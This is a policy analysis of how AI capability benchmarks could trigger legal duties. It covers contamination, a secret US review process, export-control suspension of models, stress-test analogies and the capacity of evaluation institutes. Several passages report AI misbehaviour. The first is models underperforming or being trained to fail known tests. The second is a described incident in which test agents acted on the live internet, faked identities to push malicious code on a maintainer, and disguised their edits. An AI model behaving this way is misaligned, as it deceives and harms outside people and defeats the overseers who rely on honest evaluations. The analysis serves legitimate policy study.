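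NIST's technical expertise makes it a natural choice, but the framework would give its standards legal force they lack today. A statute could let NIST issue binding rules, which would turn an advisory body into a regulator. It could also let the Commerce Secretary make NIST's standards compulsory, as the Secretary already can for federal agencies' computer security. If another regulator had to adopt the standards by reference, it would need a new rule each time NIST revised a test. The auditors' role is easier to defend because checking a model against a federal standard is fact-finding, though an auditor who chose the passing score would be closer to making law.

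Cantwell announced a framework rather than a bill, so it has no definition of a covered model or rulemaking procedure for a court to examine. It may still influence the next Congress, because she could chair the committee again in January, as she did from 2021 to 2025.

### Accountability or delay

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from the ordinary rulemaking procedure, White House review and the paperwork rules, because they think hurried AI development is far more dangerous than hurried regulation. They also argue that the ordinary process conflicts with the duty to avoid arbitrary rules, because the evidence for a threshold can go out of date while the agency is still collecting it. *Legal Considerations* adds that agencies may now regulate more cautiously because they expect to be sued. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, warned that judges would now play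 a "commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI, although *Legal Considerations* says she somewhat overstated the effect.

Supporters of the limits can argue that even specialists overlook faults in tests, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, and that a comment period lets developers and researchers report them before a benchmark has legal effect. The limits also restrain presidents. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration has already built the equivalent of a licensing regime without Congress and has refused to publish its framework. Someone who distrusts this administration has reason to want public procedures to bind the next one too, even if the next one writes better tests.

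How quickly an agency should be able to change a benchmark depends largely on whether the change is a technical matter. If CyberTest 2 only measured the same ability more accurately, few people would want 15 months of procedure. But a new test can also change which companies are covered. In the example with four invented models, replacing maths with computer tasks changed whether model C was covered. Congress could allow a fast procedure for new tasks and keep the ordinary one for changes to the ability being tested or the threshold. To use the fast procedure, Commerce would have to show that the new test's threshold marks the same level of ability as the old one's. It could not show this in the CyberTest example, because the old test no longer separates models that can break into a defended network from those that can't.

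## What happens when the government keeps the test secret?

Some tests stop working once developers have read the questions, and a public comment period shows a proposed test to everyone. When the US government set up a review of advanced AI models in the summer of 2026, it withheld the questions, the threshold, the rules of the review and the names of the companies taking part.

### Why testers hide their questions

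Developers train language models partly on text from the web, so a model may have already seen a benchmark's questions and answers if they are online. Researchers call this *contamination*. Suppose a hacking benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model can solve half of the tasks it has never seen. If 30 of the tasks were in its training data and it remembers all the answers, it will score 65 (those 30 plus half of the other 70) instead of 50. A law with a threshold of 60 would cover the model only because it had memorized answers.

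A *held-out test*, whose questions developers and the public cannot see, avoids this. The questions can still leak if the tester sends them to a model on the developer's servers, which is why the European Commission can require a provider to turn off logging.

Developers can also optimise for a known test. A developer that knew the 100 hacking tasks could train its model to fail them, while leaving the model's other hacking skills intact, and so escape the legal duties.

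American regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, with a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software for diesel cars recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that did not turn, and switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from several diesel cars on ordinary roads and found that two Volkswagen models far exceeded the limit. The Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015. Within days it told all carmakers that it would add road-like tests and would not describe them in advance.

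Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests because it knew the procedure, which is a good reason to keep a procedure unpredictable. But the emissions limit was public, and without it researchers would have had nothing to compare their measurements with. Volkswagen's software also recognised test conditions. Similarly, an AI model that can tell a test environment from real use could underperform even if the questions were secret.

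Some test questions are also dangerous to publish. A question about a failed step in growing a virus can reveal which step usually fails, and a hacking task built on an unrepaired flaw reveals the flaw. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) strongly criticizes the government's secrecy but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

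### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3, on new AI models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review with help from other officials.

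Section 3(a) orders a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies must determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The process covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that excelled at biology but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

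The same clause leaves "such a determination" to the NSA Director, who must consult several other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model has reached it. Hickok takes the second view, in which the agencies set the threshold and the Director applies it. The agencies must also "maintain" the process, so they can replace a saturated benchmark without waiting the 15 months an ordinary Commerce rule might take.

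Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. They could also give the government access to a covered model, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Developers could work with the government to select those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the partners get the model.

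Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or pre-clearance for new AI models. Section 5 adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer can therefore refuse to take part. If it does take part and thinks the NSA has misjudged its model, it cannot rely on the order in court.

The NSA's test is still a trigger evaluation, because its result determines which models the government asks to see. The Director and a few other officials decide which capability it tests, which tasks and threshold it uses, and how it is updated. In the EU, the legislature, the Commission and the provider each make some of those decisions.

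### The suspension of two Anthropic models

The government soon showed that it did not need the order to restrict a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

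The legal basis was export control. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. The letter cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 over emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

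No published test or threshold triggered the letter. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but a published standard would probably have required such a comparison, since what matters is how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

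On 26 June Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks harmful requests. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Commerce had acted under a different law, so it did not breach section 3(c). But its action gave developers a reason to doubt that they could safely ignore the voluntary review.

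A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the letter exceeded Commerce's statutory authority. That argument matters more than usual because export controls are exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

OpenAI avoided a similar letter by limiting its own release. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, at the government's request.

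### An unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August White House staff went through the final version with them, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Three sources told Axios that only companies in the process would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

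Outsiders know about the threshold only from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". The review therefore leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, even though nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

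The government has not published a list of participants either. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither side has to release the results or say whether a company took part. Anthropic promised on 30 June to give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

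Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September to enforce the request. The defendants are two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Two weeks later the government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they were almost entirely redacted.

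On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, according to a summary of its letter in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny. One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so the government was already clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework.

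The reasons for withholding the framework seem to have changed. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. By October the government was relying partly on the exemption for national security secrets. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on its claims.

Agencies have published other work on AI safety. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

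### Objections to the secret review

Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the order as letting the NSA Director both set and apply the standard. Even on Hickok's reading, the NSA helps set the threshold that its Director applies. Liu argues that nobody outside the agencies has both the expertise and the access to catch an error. That is a serious problem, because faulty tests stayed in SWE-bench Verified for 18 months even though anyone could study it, and they could stay in a classified benchmark for much longer.

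Developers also don't know where the threshold is. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a company may be unable to tell in advance whether its model qualifies, and that the criteria will not go through public comment. A developer can ask the government under section 3(b), but only once it has a model in development. Companies that helped with the draft have a head start. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

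Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the threshold were too high and missed a dangerous model, the public would have no way to find out.

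The list of trusted partners has commercial consequences too. Roughly 100 organisations had access by August, and the government had published no criteria for joining them (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). A bank that gets a model a month before its rivals can repair its systems, and perhaps build products, before they do.

### Reasons for keeping it private

Semafor defends the secrecy by pointing to how little anyone knows about AI safety. In its view, the government has no good test to hide yet, and the companies know far more than the agencies. It says the review is mainly useful for letting the government learn early what new models can do. That knowledge could be valuable for both cyberattack and cyberdefence, and the government would want to keep it private anyway.

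This is a stronger reason to keep results secret than to hide the framework. If the NSA learns that a new model can break into a certain kind of router, publishing that would help attackers before anyone could fix the routers. Publishing the maximum length of a review or how to join the partner list would not help them. Because the science is immature, publishing a crude threshold might also mislead people into trusting it, but crude tests are the ones that most need outside criticism.

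Semafor's argument fits a review whose purpose is intelligence. It fits much less well if the result decides what a company may sell.

### Voluntary reviews and binding duties

A developer can decline a voluntary review. If it takes part and the NSA wrongly designates its model, the result may be a short delay, a risk the developer accepted. But when a secret test triggers a binding duty, a developer could break the law without any way of knowing what the test's threshold was.

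Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency generally cannot enforce a rule that it should have published but did not, except against someone who had actual notice of it. Showing the rule privately to the companies concerned may therefore be enough. The publication requirement also does not cover properly classified material.

The Constitution gives some further protection. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the decision and let it respond, but that the company had no right to see the classified evidence. A developer subject to a secret AI threshold might get similar treatment, and if the threshold and the score were both classified, it could learn very little from the rest.

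The line between voluntary and binding isn't always clear. Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become standards everyone has to meet. De Mooy suspects the companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. The Fable 5 suspension supports her suspicion, although it came before the framework existed and Commerce never publicly linked the two. Congress could also make the review compulsory, as the American AI Security Act would, and a secret threshold would then raise all the problems of a secret law.

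### Publishing part of a test

A government can keep a test's questions secret and still publish much about the test. The table shows four ways to do this, which a regulator could combine.

| Design | What the public sees | What stays secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public threshold, secret questions | The ability, the passing mark and the testing conditions | The tasks | Developers can only estimate their score |
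| Sample questions | A few tasks of each kind | All other tasks | Samples can mislead or give away dangerous details |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Who reviewed the test and what they concluded | Everything they read | The public has to trust the reviewers |
| Release of retired questions | Old tasks and the scores on them | Current tasks | Errors come to light late |

De Mooy points to export controls. For decades, the rules have publicly stated the encryption key length or computer processing speed above which an exporter has duties, while the government's assessment methods have remained classified. However, a manufacturer knows its product's key length exactly, whereas nobody can determine a model's hacking ability from its design. The closest equivalent would be a compute threshold, which is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

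A regulator could instead publish a description of the test. For example, a model might be covered if it solves at least half of a set of network break-ins that would each take an expert more than a day, with ten attempts per task and refusals switched off. A developer could then build a practice version. With 40 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 50% would typically score within about 8 percentage points of that, and sometimes 16 points away. A developer that scored 20% on a similar practice test could be confident that its model was not covered, while one that scored 45% would have to ask the regulator. Only developers near the threshold would be uncertain, so they would have far better notice than the NSA's process gives.

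Publishing sample questions shows developers what format to expect and lets outsiders judge whether the tasks resemble real attacks. For weapons, a regulator would have to use harmless substitutes. WMDP, a public benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, uses questions close to the dangerous facts and excludes those judged too sensitive. However, a model may answer such substitutes well without being able to help build a weapon.

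The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and experience with both AI and cybersecurity, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds much of their work. Reviewers with security clearances who also reported to Congress would be a stronger check.

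Once a regulator replaces a test, it can publish the old one with the results. Companies could then find out whether a faulty question had pushed their model over the threshold, and researchers could check whether the test had predicted any real harm. A hacking task could usually be published once the software company had fixed the flaw, but some biology questions might have to stay secret indefinitely. The regulator would need a steady supply of new questions of equal difficulty, which is hard to achieve, as METR found when it revised its time-horizon tasks.

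De Mooy would add public rules for the review process. Each review would have a maximum length, and the model would be released by default when time ran out. She also wants written reasons, an appeal to another authority and yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed. None of these rules would reveal anything about the test questions to an attacker.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

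American bank regulators have used a partly secret test with binding consequences for years. Every year the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession, estimates how much each large bank would lose in it, and publishes the results. Since 2020 the results have set each bank's *stress capital buffer*, extra capital that the bank must hold. The buffer is the fall in the bank's capital ratio in the hypothetical recession plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio fell from 13% to 10.1% and its dividends came to 0.6%, its buffer would be 2.9% + 0.6% = 3.5%.

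The Fed publishes the recession scenario but long kept much of the detail of its models private. Timing partly substitutes for secrecy, because the test uses the bank's balance sheet from the end of December and the Fed normally publishes the final scenario in February, too late for the bank to rearrange its loans to suit it. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to hand over a frozen copy of its model before anyone outside the agency saw the questions.

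In 2019 the Fed agreed to publish more about its models, including the loss rates they produce for groups of loans and for made-up portfolios, which work much like sample questions. It declined to publish everything because it feared that banks would buy too much of the assets its models treated as safe, copy the models, and stop looking for risks themselves.

Banks complained that their buffers changed unpredictably from year to year and that they could not check the calculations. On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its models, citing changes in administrative law. Banking and business groups sued the next day, arguing that the Fed should have put its models and scenarios through notice and comment from the start. In October 2025 the Fed published the models and proposed to invite comment on important changes before using them. Governor Michael Barr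 voted against the proposal, warning that it would weaken the test and make it easier to game. In February 2026 the Fed kept the existing buffers until 2027 so it could take account of the comments.

An earlier test shows a drawback of full disclosure. Congress required a different regulator to publish the complete stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that support much of the American mortgage market. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator never changed the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, even as mortgage lending became much riskier. Any change would have required public comment. In July 2008 the regulator still described both companies as adequately capitalised, and in September the government took control of them.

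## Can government institutes build tests good enough to decide legal duties?

The power to change a test helps only if someone can build a better one. For frontier AI models, governments mostly look to UK AISI, the American centre CAISSI (formerly CAISI) and the EU's AI Office. The US National Security Agency also tests models, but in secret. Developers of leading models already give UK AISI and CAISSI early access, but neither institute's results create legal duties.

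A test that decides a legal duty has to meet a higher standard than a research test. METR could publish three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and warn readers not to trust any of them. A regulator has to decide whether the duty applies, and the company may challenge that decision in court. The tasks therefore have to resemble the danger that the law describes, and a second team running the test should get about the same result. Elicitation has to be strong, which usually requires a version of the model without its safeguards, and the tasks have to be hard enough that the newest models still fail some of them. The institute also needs secure premises to keep the questions from leaking, and a steady supply of new questions.

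### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, in which an AI agent tries to explore and take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

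Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second range built around industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results are useful, but the simulated network is an easy target. The agent starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and it is not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A law about attacks on power grids or banks could more safely use the range to clear models than to identify dangerous ones, because a model that can't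 take over an undefended network, given enough time and computing power, is unlikely to take over a defended one, while a model that succeeds may still fail against real defenders.

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for a model that succeeds 3 times in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for one that succeeds 6 times. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck. A law might apply to any model that finished the range in at least half of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would reach that threshold about 37% of the time in ten attempts, and about 3% of the time in 100.

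AISI has described a cheaper method than running 100 attempts on every model. The tester keeps adding attempts where the result is still uncertain and stops at a level of precision fixed in advance. A regulator could then stop early with a model that never gets past the first few steps and spend its money on borderline models. Fixing the stopping rule beforehand matters in a legal test because otherwise the tester could stop as soon as it got the result it wanted.

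Timing is also a problem, because evaluators can end up testing an earlier version of a model than the one users receive. Epoch AI notes that some evaluators tested an early Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. A legal test would have to apply to the version the developer releases, and to later versions that differ enough from it.

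### How much computing to allow

A model's score depends on how much computing it may use during the test, which testers usually limit in tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models much larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. Most of the team works at UK AISI.

On FrontierMath, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million per attempt raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average, but the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On the institute's 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally scored higher with large token budgets because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A fixed limit may therefore most understate the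 abilities of the newest models, which are the ones a trigger is meant to cover.

Test results also depend on what the tester tells the model during an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin may not find out for weeks. The right protocol therefore depends on the danger being tested, so a regulator can't copy it from one field to another.

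UK AISI uses a much lower limit for one of its measures, a cyber time horizon similar to METR's but set at 80% success. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. The low limit makes models comparable over the years, but AISI acknowledges that the measure understates what they can do. The limit is sensible for tracking a trend but unsuitable for a legal trigger, which should reflect what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

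According to The Decoder, the institute now tests frontier models at several budgets. A regulator could publish all the results and base the legal duty on the result at one budget. If it set that budget in dollars, at $100 per attempt for example, the test would allow more tokens as prices fell and so keep up with what attackers can afford. But this would also bring more models under the law without any official deciding that it should, much like the performance clause in California's SB 1047.

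### Running out of hard tasks

A second weakness of the horizon is that only six tasks in UK AISI's cyber suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the low token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth after the institute removed the limit. The models could differ greatly in what they can do over a week without this suite showing it.

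METR has had the same difficulty. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite it used before November 2026 were very long, which is why it distrusts measurements above 16 hours. The new version of the suite adds longer tasks, but someone has to write them, check that they are solvable and find out how long people take. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and has few timings for the six longest. Errors in those estimates would make the horizon wrong too.

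Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. Simulated networks are especially easy to recognise if they lack the clutter of a real company's network. Making them more realistic would help, but it costs money and can be dangerous, as UK AISI discovered in July 2026.

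### A rough budget

No institute publishes the cost of a legally reliable test programme, but published figures allow an estimate. Running the models is fairly cheap. UK AISI's 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts each at up to 50 million tokens, use at most 17.75 billion tokens per model. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $18,000. However, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites one comparison in which the same tasks cost up to 33 times as much, depending on the software that connected the model to its tools.

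People cost much more. Suppose an institute covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and automated AI research, writes 50 new tasks in each field twice a year, and tests ten models a year. Three experts attempt each task, each taking 40 hours at $100 an hour. The institute also employs 15 technical staff per field at $250,000 each, including overheads.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
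|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 4 fields × 15 people × $250,000 | $15 million |
| Timing experts on new tasks | 4 fields × 2 renewals × 50 tasks × 3 experts × 40 hours × $100 | $4.8 million |
| Running the models | 10 models × 4 fields × $18,000 | $0.7 million |
| **Total** | | **about $20.5 million** |

The staffing, pay and task numbers are assumptions, and the total is more likely to be too low than too high because it leaves out secure buildings, lawyers and any laboratory experiments. The experts' time also limits how quickly an institute can renew a test. Each renewal takes 6,000 expert hours per field, so ten experts working full time would need 15 weeks, more than half of the six months between renewals.

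Congress has considered similar amounts. A bill to establish CAISI in law would give it $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, which would leave room for the items missing from the table.

### Three institutes compared

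CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two years before. At $250,000 per person, that would pay for 40 people and nothing else. UK AISI has far more, but published comparisons differ on how much. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's, or slightly under $60 million.

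| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | Roughly $60–80 million | About €9 million in evaluation contracts offered in 2025, besides its staff |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Over 100 technical staff | Over 125 in 2025, in all roles |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Legal power to demand it |
| Results on named models | Publication halted in June 2026 | Published regularly | No formal evaluation announced |

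CAISI's problems go beyond money. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute, NIST, has been CAISI's acting director since. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Before that, White House officials had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

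The centre has also moved closer to the president's staff. In October CNA reported that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hope that closer ties will bring the centre money and the influence it needs. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington but found that the centre had little effect on the government's decision to block Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

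If a CAISI score triggered a legal duty, a court would want to know who had decided the score. An informal reporting line is a bad answer because, even if nobody has ever interfered with a result, neither the developer nor the public could check that.

UK AISI has the strongest published record of the three. According to its parent department's annual report for the year to March (DSIT, 2026), the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, employs over 100 technical staff and has access agreements with the major developers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. That difference partly reflects what the companies chose to mention.

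The British institute is also close to politics. According to AISI, its chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. But it publishes results that let outsiders check some of its reasoning, such as its warnings about token limits and the six long tasks.

However, UK AISI has no power to demand a model, so it depends on developers to supply the right version and switch off the safeguards. Developers cooperate partly because they get free expert testing and the score triggers no legal duty. If it did, a developer could hand over a weaker version, delay, or leave the arrangement. The institute's good record under voluntary agreements is therefore weak evidence that it could do the same work as a regulator.

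The AI Office, by contrast, can require access to a model's weights but has yet to show publicly that it can run a demanding test. Many of its staff work on other parts of AI policy. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluations, divided among risks including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. That sum, spread over several fields and more than one year, is well below the rough budget above, although the Office could save money by starting from tasks others have built.

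### When a test reached real people

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, they stopped the tests and isolated the machines. The institute had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

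In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute has found no resulting harm and plans a review by METR.

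No agent broke out of its test environment. The institute had left internet access open so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Both choices are common in tests of a model's full ability, so any regulator that wants such tests will face the same risk. The institute's monitoring was not designed to watch an evaluation as it ran, and its staff had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people outside the test.

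The incident also raises doubts about how well such runs work as measurements. One agent left public messages telling others working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Their attempts were no longer independent, so counting successes would overstate what each agent could do alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules. If a legal duty had depended on those runs, the developer would have had good grounds to contest the result. The institute also can't yet tell when the agents knew they were acting in the real world, so the incident does not establish how they behave when they think they are being tested.

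The institute is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that each task can be solved in the intended way. These changes are needed, but they could alter scores. A model that can't reach the internet may do worse on the same task than it did in June, so a regulator would have to rerun older models before comparing them with newer ones. A security investigation in the middle of a review could also push it past the 60-day limit in the American AI Security Act, leaving the developer free to release the model untested.

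### Buying tests or building them

Governments struggle to hire people who could build these tests, because such people can earn far more at AI companies, as Kratsios told Congress in July. Governments can partly get around this by hosting tests that others supply. NIST opened a platform for this, the AI Technology Evaluation, in summer 2026. Outside organisations contribute datasets that nobody else can see, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores. Models can't have trained on the questions, and the same scoring rule applies to every developer.

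NIST's platform launched with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks as capacity allows (NIST, 2026). The first three tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, and none measures a dangerous ability. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks. For a legal trigger, the platform is useful mainly as an example of how to keep test questions secret while publishing the method.

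An institute can also build tests with a company. CAISI and Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, announced a partnership in February 2025. More than a year and a half later, Scale published the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem. Its 600 questions, which are secret, cover chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. CAISI chose the subject, experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

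Scale ran about 30 models on DualChem. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed considerably from the experts'. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

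DualChem shows that a small government team can get an expert test made in a field it considers important. The test would need more work before it could trigger legal duties. Its accuracy figure measures the model's knowledge, but a legal duty would probably depend on how much the model helps someone who lacks that knowledge, so a regulator would have to find out what level of accuracy provides that help. Its results on refusals would be of little use if the test were run with refusals switched off. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the analysis and policy decisions belong to the government.

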